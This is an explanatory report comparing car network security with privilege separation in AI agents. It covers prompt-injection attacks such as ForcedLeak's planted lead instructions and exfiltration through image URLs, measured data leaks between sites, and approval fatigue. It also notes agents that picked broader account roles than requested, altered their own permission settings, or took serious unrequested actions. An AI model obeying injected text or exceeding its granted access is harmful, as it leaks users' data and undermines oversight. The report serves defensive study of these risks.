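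Google released a simpler version first. Parker wrote in December 2025 that it tracked only the sites where the agent could act and kept no separate list of sites it could only read. *Future Mode Part 2*, a Google post from August (Berschadski, 2026), describes the critic, the limit to relevant sites and human approval as protections for auto browse. It doesn't mention separate lists, so it is unclear whether Chrome now enforces both lists.

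Google extended the feature to paying subscribers on Android phones in the United States on 18 August 2026, according to *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026). *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that by October, subscribers in India could use it on computers and Android phones. Google warned these subscribers that web pages can contain instructions meant to manipulate the agent.

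Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested Chrome and six other browsers with AI agents in January and February 2026. They built pages that embedded other websites and asked each agent to summarise what it saw. Gemini in Chrome read the embedded content even when it came from a different site, which is consistent with Chrome not yet enforcing the list of readable sites. Gemini read other open tabs only with the user's permission.

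An attacker could use this access to steal data if an injection also succeeded. The researchers demonstrated the complete theft only on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. For Chrome, they showed that the necessary conditions existed but did not try to develop an injection that would defeat its other protections. They also found it unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious input.

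Google acknowledged the report and gave what the researchers called a thoughtful response. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised users that Chrome is among the more powerful and therefore riskier browsers, while Brave, Edge and Firefox are more limited but safer. Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington's news service that "browser agents aren't ready for the public".

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often such leaks happen, though not in Chrome. In each run, an agent handled private data on one page, then visited another page with an injection requesting that data. Atlas wrote the exact data into the second page in 99 of 150 runs, even though the researchers had not refined the injections against it.

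Wang and colleagues also built a defence, SOPGuard, for the open-source browser BrowserOS. Like FIDES, it uses labels that follow the data, but each label names the website the data came from. The user has to approve before the agent enters labelled data on a different site. SOPGuard stopped every leak in their benchmark and increased running time by about 2% to 6%. It would catch the transfer from mailbox to forum that Chrome's lists allow, but it would also interrupt the user about transfers they wanted.

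An ordinary programming flaw also gave attackers a way into Chrome's assistant, Gemini, which runs in a side panel that can read local files, take screenshots and use the camera and microphone. Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini’s camera, mic, and file access* (2026) reported that a browser extension with few permissions could insert its own code into the panel and use those abilities. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found the flaw, as ITPro's *Flaw in Chrome’s Gemini Live gave attackers access to user cameras* reported, and Google fixed it in January 2026. The critic would probably not have helped, because the extension's code didn't need the planner to propose an action.

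Google attacks its own agent with automatically generated malicious sites and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaking its boundaries. But neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an attack success rate, so outsiders can't tell how often the critic stops an injection that has taken over the planner, or how often it blocks an action the user wanted.

### What crosses each boundary

In the first three systems below, text passes from a model that reads untrusted input to one that acts. Chrome has two rows because its planner both reads untrusted input and acts, and the boundary around the critic is separate.

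| System | What crosses | In what form | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The reader's summary of the emails | JSON fields, some of them free text | A program that looks for suspicious patterns, but only recorded them in the tests |
| ORBIT | The quarantined model's summary of each tool result | Free text | Nobody |
| Twin Agent | The Explore Agent's advice on the next step | Free text of up to 100 or 200 characters | Software that enforces the length limit, and a language model that looks for injections |
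| Chrome, from websites to the planner | Content from the web pages the agent uses | Page content | A function that decides which sites are relevant, and a classifier that looks for injections |
| Chrome, from the planner to the browser | Each proposed action | An action, which the critic sees only as metadata | The critic, fixed rules for some addresses and sites, and the user for some sensitive actions |

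## Why separation erodes as features are added

Twin Agent and Chrome let some untrusted text reach the model that acts, because an agent that sees more can do more. The same pressure continues after release, as each new feature gives developers a reason to open another route from untrusted input to privileged actions. A separation that was sound at launch may therefore not be sound a few years later.

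The erosion of a boundary is easier to suspect than to prove, because the evidence has to show that the boundary once stopped an attack it now lets through. That requires tests from at least two dates, and most published attacks test a system at only one. The researchers who broke into the 2014 Jeep and the 2020 Leaf found weak boundaries in both cars, but their findings don't show whether those boundaries had ever been strong.

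### New features need new crossings

Steering is the clearest example in cars, because Valasek and Miller used automatic parking and lane keeping to turn the wheel. In a typical parking system, one unit reads the sensors, calculates the wheel position and sends it over the car's network to the steering unit. Designers can limit the danger by making the steering unit accept parking commands only at very low speed, or lane-keeping commands only for small movements. Such limits are harder to apply to adaptive cruise control and collision braking, which have to work at full speed.

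*A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Valasek and Miller, 2014) compared the published network layouts of 21 cars, including several older models. The Toyota Prius went from 23 control units in 2006 to 40 in 2014, and Infiniti's sedans went from 11 to 34. Carmakers mostly attached the new units to existing networks because that was easier than adding wiring. In six of the 14 newest cars, at least one unit that received wireless signals shared a network with one that could physically control the car.

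The Prius lost this kind of separation between 2006 and 2010. In the 2006 model, a gateway separated the Bluetooth unit's network from the one with the steering and brakes, and the car had none of the driver-assistance features that the survey looked for. By 2010, the Prius had adaptive cruise control, self-parking and a pre-collision system, and its Bluetooth unit was on the same network as the power steering. An attacker who took over the Bluetooth unit would no longer have had to cross a gateway to reach the steering, and the new features would have made the steering easier to control.

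Toyota's engineers may not have thought of this as removing a protection. Valasek and Miller had rarely seen carmakers divide a network for security, and thought carmakers usually did it because the different buses couldn't communicate directly. The 2006 gateway connected three types of network, so its main job may have been to translate between them. When a barrier exists for some other reason, engineers may remove it once that reason is gone, without knowing that it also keeps attackers out.

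Some features require a connection between untrusted inputs and safety-critical controls. For cars to avoid collisions by exchanging radio signals, a wireless unit in each car has to receive signals from strangers' cars and send messages that control the brakes or steering. Designers can check and limit those messages, but they can't isolate the wireless unit from those controls.

Adding a connector to an agent is like adding a new unit to a car's bus. The connector links the agent to another service, such as a calendar, a customer database or a chat channel, and can bring in new text to read, new actions, or both. For example, Microsoft closed EchoLeak's route in 2025, but a year later a newer Copilot agent that could send messages to the user's inbox gave attackers another way to get data out.

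Developers can put an agent in a sandbox and open only the connections it needs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. The quickest way to avoid that work is to allow more access than the capability needs.

### How one tool adds eight paths

The number of possible attack paths grows faster than the number of tools. Suppose an assistant has four tools that read untrusted input (mail, web pages, shared documents and calendar invitations) and three that take actions (sending mail, editing files and making payments). An injection that arrives through any of the four reading tools could target any of the three action tools, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 paths.

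The developer then adds a chat connector that can both read and post messages. The assistant now has five ways to read and four ways to act, which raises the number of paths from 12 to 5 × 4 = 20. The number of paths has grown by two-thirds, although the number of tools has grown by only a seventh. Of the eight new paths, three lead from chat messages to the old actions, four lead from the old sources to posting in chat, and one leads from chat back to chat, for example from a public channel to a private one.

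In general, an agent with *r* reading tools and *a* acting tools has *r* × *a* paths, and adding a tool that does both creates *r* + *a* + 1 more. Each such tool therefore adds more paths than the last. A second connector of this kind would give the assistant 30 paths.

This count is only a rough guide to risk, because some paths are harmless and some attacks take more than one step, such as an injection that the agent saves in a file and reads again the next day. The growth matters most if developers review each combination separately. With a system of trust labels like FIDES, they can instead label each source and write a rule for each action. The new connector then raises the number of decisions from seven to nine, rather than from 12 to 20. But a wrong label has wider effects, since one mislabelled source could leave every action open to it.

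### ForcedLeak and the address that expired

A rule can also become unsafe even when nobody changes it. This happened with Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with a company's customer records. Noma Security called the resulting attack ForcedLeak, and Salesforce fixed the flaw in September 2025.

The attack began with a Web-to-Lead form, which companies put on their websites to collect visitors' details. Salesforce stores each submission as a sales lead. An attacker could put instructions in a submission, and Agentforce followed them when it later processed the lead. The agent could then collect private data, such as customers' email addresses, and put it in the URL of an image. As in EchoLeak, the request for the image would send the data to whoever controlled that URL.

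Salesforce's content security policy was supposed to prevent this by permitting only approved addresses, but one approved domain had expired and anyone could buy it. Noma called the result "a trusted exfiltration channel" in a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users.

The allow-list entry was presumably safe when Salesforce added it. It became unsafe because the domain's registration lapsed, even though nobody had edited the list. The safety of an allow-list of web addresses depends on who owns them, and an owner who stops paying for the registration loses the address. The Salesforce case is the best-documented example of a stale rule in an AI agent.

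The Web-to-Lead form had also become more dangerous. Salesforce offered the form long before it offered agents, and back then a stranger's instructions in it would at most have confused a salesperson. They became an attack once a model read them and could act on them. Hardy's compiler failed in a similar way, after someone gave new authority to code that had been correct.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later and released new controls on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Noma published its findings on 25 September. The flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

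Salesforce regained control of the expired domain, which fixed that one entry. It also began restricting its agents to sending output only to a list of trusted addresses, according to The Hacker News (2025). The second fix is more general, but this list could become outdated too if nobody checks who owns each address. Noma said the new controls were also meant to keep the trusted domains maintained.

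There is no equally clear example from cars. The Leaf's gateway let through far more diagnostic messages than it probably needed to, but nobody outside Nissan knows whether the list of allowed messages grew over time or was that broad from the start.

### Approval that becomes automatic

Requiring a person to approve each action is also a boundary, and there are better measurements of how it erodes. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The two figures may cover different users and versions, so they don't establish that the rate rose.

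A high approval rate could simply mean that most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to pay attention when there is something substantial to consider.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because every tester saw one clearly dangerous command. Testers who saw it early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. That could explain why even the early rate was so low, but it doesn't explain the drop as easily.

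Users also make permanent exceptions to avoid permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some of these rules allowed every command. Many more allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because such programs can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

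Some agents could also alter their own permission settings.

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of these decisions instead of the user. It released a preview on 24 March 2026 and made the mode available to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

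Auto mode also restores some of the lost separation by ignoring users' broadest exceptions while it is on. Those exceptions stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. Auto mode should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and auto mode detected that Claude had instead chosen a role with full control of the account.

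Unlike the testers, the classifier did not get worse as sessions got longer. But when Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, attacked it with synthetic cases, it missed 12% of them. It still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

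### Sharing a chip to save money

Separate hardware costs more than shared hardware. Valasek and Miller recommended isolating wireless units from safety-critical ones, but admitted in 2014 that such design changes were expensive and would take years. Since then, chipmakers have offered carmakers ways to save money by combining functions that used to run on separate chips.

The head units in some Chinese cars use a Unisoc chip that contains both a cellular modem and the main processor, which runs Android. The modem handles signals from outside, and the main processor runs the apps and holds the user's data. *God Mode On* (2025), by Kaspersky's industrial security team (ICS CERT), shows that an attacker who takes over the modem on this chip can reach the main processor, although engineers commonly assume that the two are isolated.

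The researchers took over the modem remotely through a bug in how it handled 3G signals. They then found more than one way to get from the modem to the memory the main processor used. To show that they controlled the head unit, they ran the video game Doom on its screen without any action by the user.

A software update can fix the error in the modem, but one of the routes from the modem to the main processor is part of the hardware, so Unisoc can remove it only from future chips. Kaspersky (2024) had announced the flaws a year earlier and said the affected chips were also used in phones, tablets and telecommunications equipment. A carmaker that buys such a chip can't easily check the boundary inside it, because only the manufacturer knows how the parts interact.

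Control of the head unit did not give the researchers control of the car, because the car's gateway was still a separate barrier. Kaspersky ICS CERT says an attacker would also need a configuration error in the gateway to affect other control units. The researchers didn't report getting past the gateway.

Carmakers are now combining functions that are less closely related. In January 2025, WardsAuto reported from the CES trade show on a Qualcomm chip that runs both dashboard systems and driver assistance. Qualcomm said the chip saved carmakers 25% to 50% compared with two separate chips. According to WardsAuto, the industry had been cautious about combining the two but was quickly becoming more open to it.

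By June 2026 the chip was in mass production, and carmakers had chosen it for nine models, according to Gasgoo's *Cockpit-Driving Fusion, Qualcomm Unveils Another Major Move* (2026). Qualcomm also wants AI agents to run on its combined platforms, where they could use the driver-assistance sensors as well as the microphones and screens. Reading a camera is much less dangerous than controlling the brakes, but an agent that takes in messages and web pages would run on the same chip as software that helps drive the car.

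GM (2025) plans to replace dozens of separate units with one central computer, starting with an electric Cadillac in 2028. The computer will coordinate propulsion, steering, braking, infotainment and safety. GM says the design will uphold its cybersecurity standards.

Software and hardware can keep a compromised music app from reaching the brakes even on a shared computer, by dividing one chip into parts with separate memory and different permissions. Engineers may also find it easier to check one well-designed computer than dozens of units from different suppliers. But the division depends on the chip working as intended. The Unisoc chip didn't, and if a chip that also ran driver assistance had the same kind of flaw, there might be no separate gateway to block an attacker.

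Agent developers can similarly save money by using one model where a design such as Twin Agent needs two. Vendors can reduce this pressure by paying for the protection themselves. Anthropic used to charge Claude Code users for the extra text that auto mode's classifier processes, but stopped when it made auto mode the default.

### Separations that became stronger

Adding features does not always erode separation. In the broadest public study, cars became more divided as they gained control units. Galois' *Vehicle E/E Architectures* summarises this study, which the research company and two partners did for NHTSA on 23 models from 14 manufacturers, built between about 2010 and 2020. The simplest cars went from about five control units to about 20, but the average number of units on each bus fell steadily because carmakers also added buses.

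An attacker who controls one of a car's electronic units can send messages to every other unit on the same bus. If 20 units share one bus, 190 pairs can communicate directly. If the same units are split evenly among four buses, only 40 pairs can, and a gateway can check messages between buses. A car can therefore gain many features and still become better separated if its units are divided among more buses.

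Galois found that the typical design had changed too. Around 2010, most of the connections were improvised, and an ordinary unit might double as a gateway. Central gateways began to appear around 2015, and by 2020 more cars had separate networks for different functions, such as driver assistance and entertainment.

In the 2011 Ford F-150 pickup, Galois found several possible paths from the units with wireless connections to the power steering. The 2015 model had a central gateway between them. The 2021 hybrid also had a central gateway, but its entertainment module bypassed it by connecting two buses directly. An image-processing module also joined two buses that should have been separate. Galois could only guess that Ford had done this to save money or improve performance. The 2015 truck was the most expensive version and the 2021 one was a hybrid, so some of the differences may come from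 the version rather than the year.

Infiniti's sedans also lost separation and later regained some of it. In Valasek and Miller's survey, the 2006 car's Bluetooth unit had no connection to the control network. The 2010 car had one network for everything, including the Bluetooth unit and the brakes. The 2014 car had four networks. Its brakes and steering were on different networks from the cellular and Bluetooth unit, but its engine still shared a network with that unit.

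These studies relied on technical documents, which show how a car's units connect but not how well its software works. Galois also assumed that a central gateway blocks every attack, so its study would probably have counted the 2020 Leaf as protected. The study is therefore good evidence that carmakers improved their network layouts but weak evidence that the gateways block attacks.

Some companies strengthened a boundary after researchers broke it. Tesla added code signing, and Salesforce began checking its agents' output. Carmakers can also make such repairs faster than in 2014, when Valasek and Miller found few manufacturers that could update a car remotely. GM says more than 4.5 million of its vehicles can now receive remote updates to their systems. But GM expects its 2028 platform to deliver ten times as many updates for new features, so a car's boundaries could change much more often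 after it is sold, with updates strengthening or weakening them.

### Decay or original weakness

Some boundaries clearly weakened, but the public record does not show that separation generally erodes. In several of the best-known failures, the boundary was already unsound in the first version anyone examined.

| Boundary | Earlier evidence | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prius, Bluetooth to steering | Gateway between them in 2006 | Same network in 2010 | Decay |
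| F-150, wireless units to steering | No gateway in 2011, gateway in 2015 | Gateway bypassed in 2021 | Improvement, then apparent decay |
| Salesforce's list of approved addresses | Entry presumably safe when added | Domain expired by 2025 | Decay |
| Claude Code users' approval | 17% of dangerous commands refused early in a session | 5% refused after 50 requests | Decay of a check that was already weak |
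| Jeep's inner chip | None | Accepted unsigned software in the 2014 model | Unsound when examined |
| Tesla's gateway | Accepted unsigned software in 2016 | Signature check, with later flaws repaired | Unsound, then stronger |
| Unisoc's modem and main processor | None | Flaw built into the hardware | Never sound |
| Leaf's gateway | None | Diagnostic messages let through in the 2020 model | Unknown |

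New features can make a flawed boundary more dangerous without weakening it. The Jeep's inner chip would have accepted unsigned software whether or not the car could park itself. But without computer-controlled steering, an attacker who got past the chip would have had much less to control.

The published record probably also makes erosion look more common than it is. Researchers choose products that look breakable and publish when they succeed, so a gateway that has stayed secure for ten years is unlikely to have a paper about it. Galois avoided some of this bias by choosing popular models with varied designs instead of known failures, and its study is the one that found separation improving on average.

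## Where the comparison between cars and AI agents fails

Carmakers isolated untrusted inputs better partly by moving electronic units onto different networks, and the cars still worked. Agent developers often can't separate inputs from actions this way, because the action a user wants depends on the untrusted input. Agents and cars also differ in the form of that input, what attackers want, the law and the harm a failure causes.

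### A brake can ignore the radio

A car's brakes don't need anything from the radio to stop the car. If a carmaker cut every connection between them, the driver would lose some conveniences, but the brakes would work as before.

An agent that answers an email has to base its reply on what the email says, so the sender must have some influence over the reply. This is why Dongol considers noninterference too strict for agents. Removing all the sender's influence would make the agent safe but unable to do its job.

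*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that fixes bugs reported by strangers. In a strict dual-model design, the acting model couldn't read the report and would have to guess what was wrong in a project that might have thousands of files.

Agents ordinarily do tasks that depend on outsiders' content, which is unusual for a car's controls. A carmaker can often ask whether a connection is necessary at all, but an agent developer more often has to decide how much of the outsider's content to let through, and in what form. There are exceptions to this contrast. An agent that only summarises email for its user doesn't need a tool for sending messages, so its developer can remove that tool. And a car that avoids collisions by exchanging radio signals has to let strangers' signals affect its brakes.

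### Fixed fields and free text

Carmakers decide in advance what each CAN message means. A gateway can therefore check that a steering angle is within the permitted range, and an attacker can't invent a new command by wording a message cleverly.

An email has no such fields, and no rule of grammar separates facts from instructions in its text. If a supplier writes that customers should now pay into a different account, that sentence is a fact about the supplier, but an agent that pays bills could also treat it as an instruction.

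This is why David C warns against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and an applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. He concludes that some risk will always remain, and that a language model may not be a good fit for a system that can't tolerate that risk.

That argument is about a single model reading a single stream of text. Developers have more control over what one model passes to another. Jacob and colleagues tested a dual-model design in which the quarantined model can tell the acting model only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the developer wrote. They built three agents this way:

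- The shopping agent gets two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. It uses the median of each score.
- The calendar agent gets a list of the times another person has proposed for a meeting, chosen from fixed one-hour slots.
- The bug-fixing agent gets a category from a list of about 50, an estimate of how large the fix will be, and numbers that identify suspicious files and lines. It also gets a repair plan written by another model that hasn't read the bug report.

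| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success rate, undefended | Attack success rate, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The attacks were simple and fixed, but rewording them wouldn't have helped the attacker, because a score or a time slot can't contain an instruction. This guarantee covers only text that passes through the quarantined model. The shopping agent still reads the rest of the product page directly, so the design protects it from hostile reviewers but not from a hostile seller.

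The dual-model defence did not measurably reduce the success rates of the shopping and calendar agents, but the bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to the importance of ordinary language in bug reports. The fix for SQL injection has no such drawback, because the database can store any surname in full without treating it as a command, whereas the dual-model defence works by discarding the text.

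These results are compatible with David C's argument. The quarantined model is as easy to confuse as before, and ordinary software provides the protection by restricting the model's answers. But the results also show that the comparison with SQL injection isn't entirely misleading, because developers can enforce a boundary between two models that they can't enforce inside one.

As in other dual-model designs, a correctly formatted value can still be false. Cars have the same problem with forged speed readings. Jacob and colleagues say their design doesn't prevent deception. A false bug report could still send the agent to irrelevant code, and someone who wrote most of a product's reviews could control its median score.

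Finding a suitable format also takes work. The format for bug reports needed considerable testing and suits only that task. A carmaker can define a car's messages before selling the car, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant doesn't know what users will ask for. Filtering by format therefore transfers well from cars to agents with one narrow job, but poorly to general-purpose assistants.

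### What criminals want from a car or an agent

In June 2026 Kaspersky discovered malware that criminals were spreading to car head units. Kaspersky's *Botnet on the road* describes this as the first documented case of malware reaching head units through an automatic update service. The car incidents the company had covered before were mostly leaks from manufacturers' servers or experiments by researchers.

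The malware affected head units with software from DoFun, a Chinese company that says it serves more than 30 million vehicle owners. It arrived through the program that installs DoFun's updates, so the owner didn't have to do anything. It generated fake ad views and added the head unit to a proxy network, which lets other people send their internet traffic through the car's connection. DoFun told Kaspersky that it had fixed the problems, according to The Record.

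ThaiCERT's *Malware Hijacks Android Car Head Units* (2026) notes that the malware's purpose was fraud and a proxy network "rather than direct vehicle control". The malware could download more code, so the criminals could have installed something more harmful later. But nothing published suggests that they tried to reach the brakes or steering.

Researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *Android car head units infected with proxy botnet malware* explained that a head unit typically contains nothing of value to an attacker. The criminals wanted its internet connection, which they could use without crossing a gateway. The case therefore doesn't show whether the gateways in these cars would have stopped them.

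Criminals have more reason to cross the boundary in an agent than in a car, because the agent's privileged actions are often what they want. An agent may be able to read a company's files or spend its user's money, and attackers in one of the two campaigns on live websites were already trying to get agents to make payments. Attacking an agent can also be much cheaper. Valasek and Miller had to buy a Jeep and take it apart, while someone who wants to attack a popular assistant can subscribe to it and test malicious emails on it.

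Agent developers therefore shouldn't take comfort from the rarity of criminal attacks on steering and brakes. This argument is based on attackers' motives and costs, because attacks on agents have also caused little confirmed damage so far. David C points out that attackers will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so a company that logs failed tool calls may notice them early. Logging won't help if the attacker practises on a separate account and sends the victim only the finished version.

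### Approval for cars and guidance for agents

Many countries don't let a carmaker sell a new model until an authority has approved it. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), makes cybersecurity a condition of that approval in the countries that apply it. Some countries outside Europe also apply UNECE's vehicle rules.

The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer didn't assess all the listed threats, didn't protect against a risk it had identified, or didn't test its protections enough. One listed threat is an attacker who uses an unprotected gateway to get around the separation between networks and send CAN messages, much as Valasek and Miller did in the Jeep.

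After a car model is approved, the manufacturer must renew the certificate for its security processes at least every three years. At least once a year, it must report any new attacks and confirm that its protections still work. It must tell the authority about every change to the car model that affects cybersecurity, and the authority can then order new tests. These duties could reveal a boundary that weakens as the manufacturer adds features.

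The regulation is less specific about the boundary itself. To address the gateway threat, it requires manufacturers to follow best practices for design and integration, but says only that they "should" consider ways to detect malicious messages on the internal network. It doesn't specify what a gateway must block, so an authority might not have objected to the Leaf's list of diagnostic messages.

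Approval makes one company responsible for the whole car. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval and that they must manage the risks from their suppliers. However, the regulation leaves replacement parts to other laws. DoFun supplies software for head units that people install after buying a car, so the car's approval might not have covered the units the malware infected.

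According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group was reviewing proposed changes to the regulation in September 2026. The changes concern vehicles built in several stages and the arrangements for approval authorities. The United States relies on NHTSA's voluntary guidance and on recalls such as the Jeep's.

An ordinary email assistant needs no comparable approval in late 2026. The closest law is the European Union's AI Act, which puts its strictest requirements on uses it classes as high-risk. These include screening job applicants, as in David C's example, but generally not summarising email.

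The high-risk requirements don't apply yet either. The law firm Cooley reports that an amendment extending their deadlines came into force on 27 July 2026. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component.

Developers and companies that use agents also have official guidance. David C relates his advice to TS 104 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI from the European standards body ETSI. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced guidance on adopting agents, written with five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. As quoted by TinyFish, the guidance advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

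Two later US documents use the term "super intelligence" for AI. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. A successful prompt injection falls outside this definition because an adversary directed the action, so companies would have to treat it as an ordinary security incident. NIST (2026) also published a draft classification of attacks on agents in November and is accepting comments until 18 December.

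Agents are often easier to repair than cars, as EchoLeak and the Jeep recall showed, but the public got more information about the Jeep repair than about the EchoLeak one.

Parts of the car rules would suit agents, especially the duty to report changes that affect security. Approving a fixed design would be harder because a vendor may replace the model several times a year, and a user can connect a new service in minutes. The model, the software around it and the connected services may also come from different companies, so regulators would first have to decide which company is responsible for the whole agent.

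### Physical injury, leaks and unwanted payments

An attack on a car can injure people within seconds. In 2025 Kaspersky's researchers got into one manufacturer's system for communicating with its connected cars, through a flaw in a contractor's public application. Attackers could have forced gear changes or turned off the engine while someone was driving, as ohsem.me (2025) reported. Cars can leak data too; the researchers who attacked the Leaf recorded conversations inside it.

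An agent that can use only email, files and payments mainly puts data and money at risk. Some of this damage is reversible. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, and a bank can sometimes return a payment, but nobody can make a leaked document secret again. The agencies' advice to favour reversible actions therefore works better for editing files than for sending them.

Agents can take more time to act than cars can. A car can't hold a braking command while someone reviews it, and it may have no safe way to stop immediately on a busy road. Most office tasks can wait a few minutes, and an agent that is unsure can usually hold off without causing much harm. Agent developers can therefore use delays and human approval where carmakers can't, although people approve too readily when an agent asks them often.

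An agent can cause physical harm too if one of its tools controls a door lock, a heating system, factory equipment or a car. It could also do so indirectly, for example by changing a dose in a medical record. There is no well-documented case of a prompt injection injuring someone, but Qualcomm already wants agents to run on the same chips as driver-assistance systems.

An AI agent that controls physical equipment combines the difficulties of both fields. It has to read free text from strangers, and a mistake can injure someone before anyone can intervene. Its developers can't rely on undoing the action, so the equipment needs its own limits, like the speed check in the Jeep's control units, that work even if the agent is deceived.
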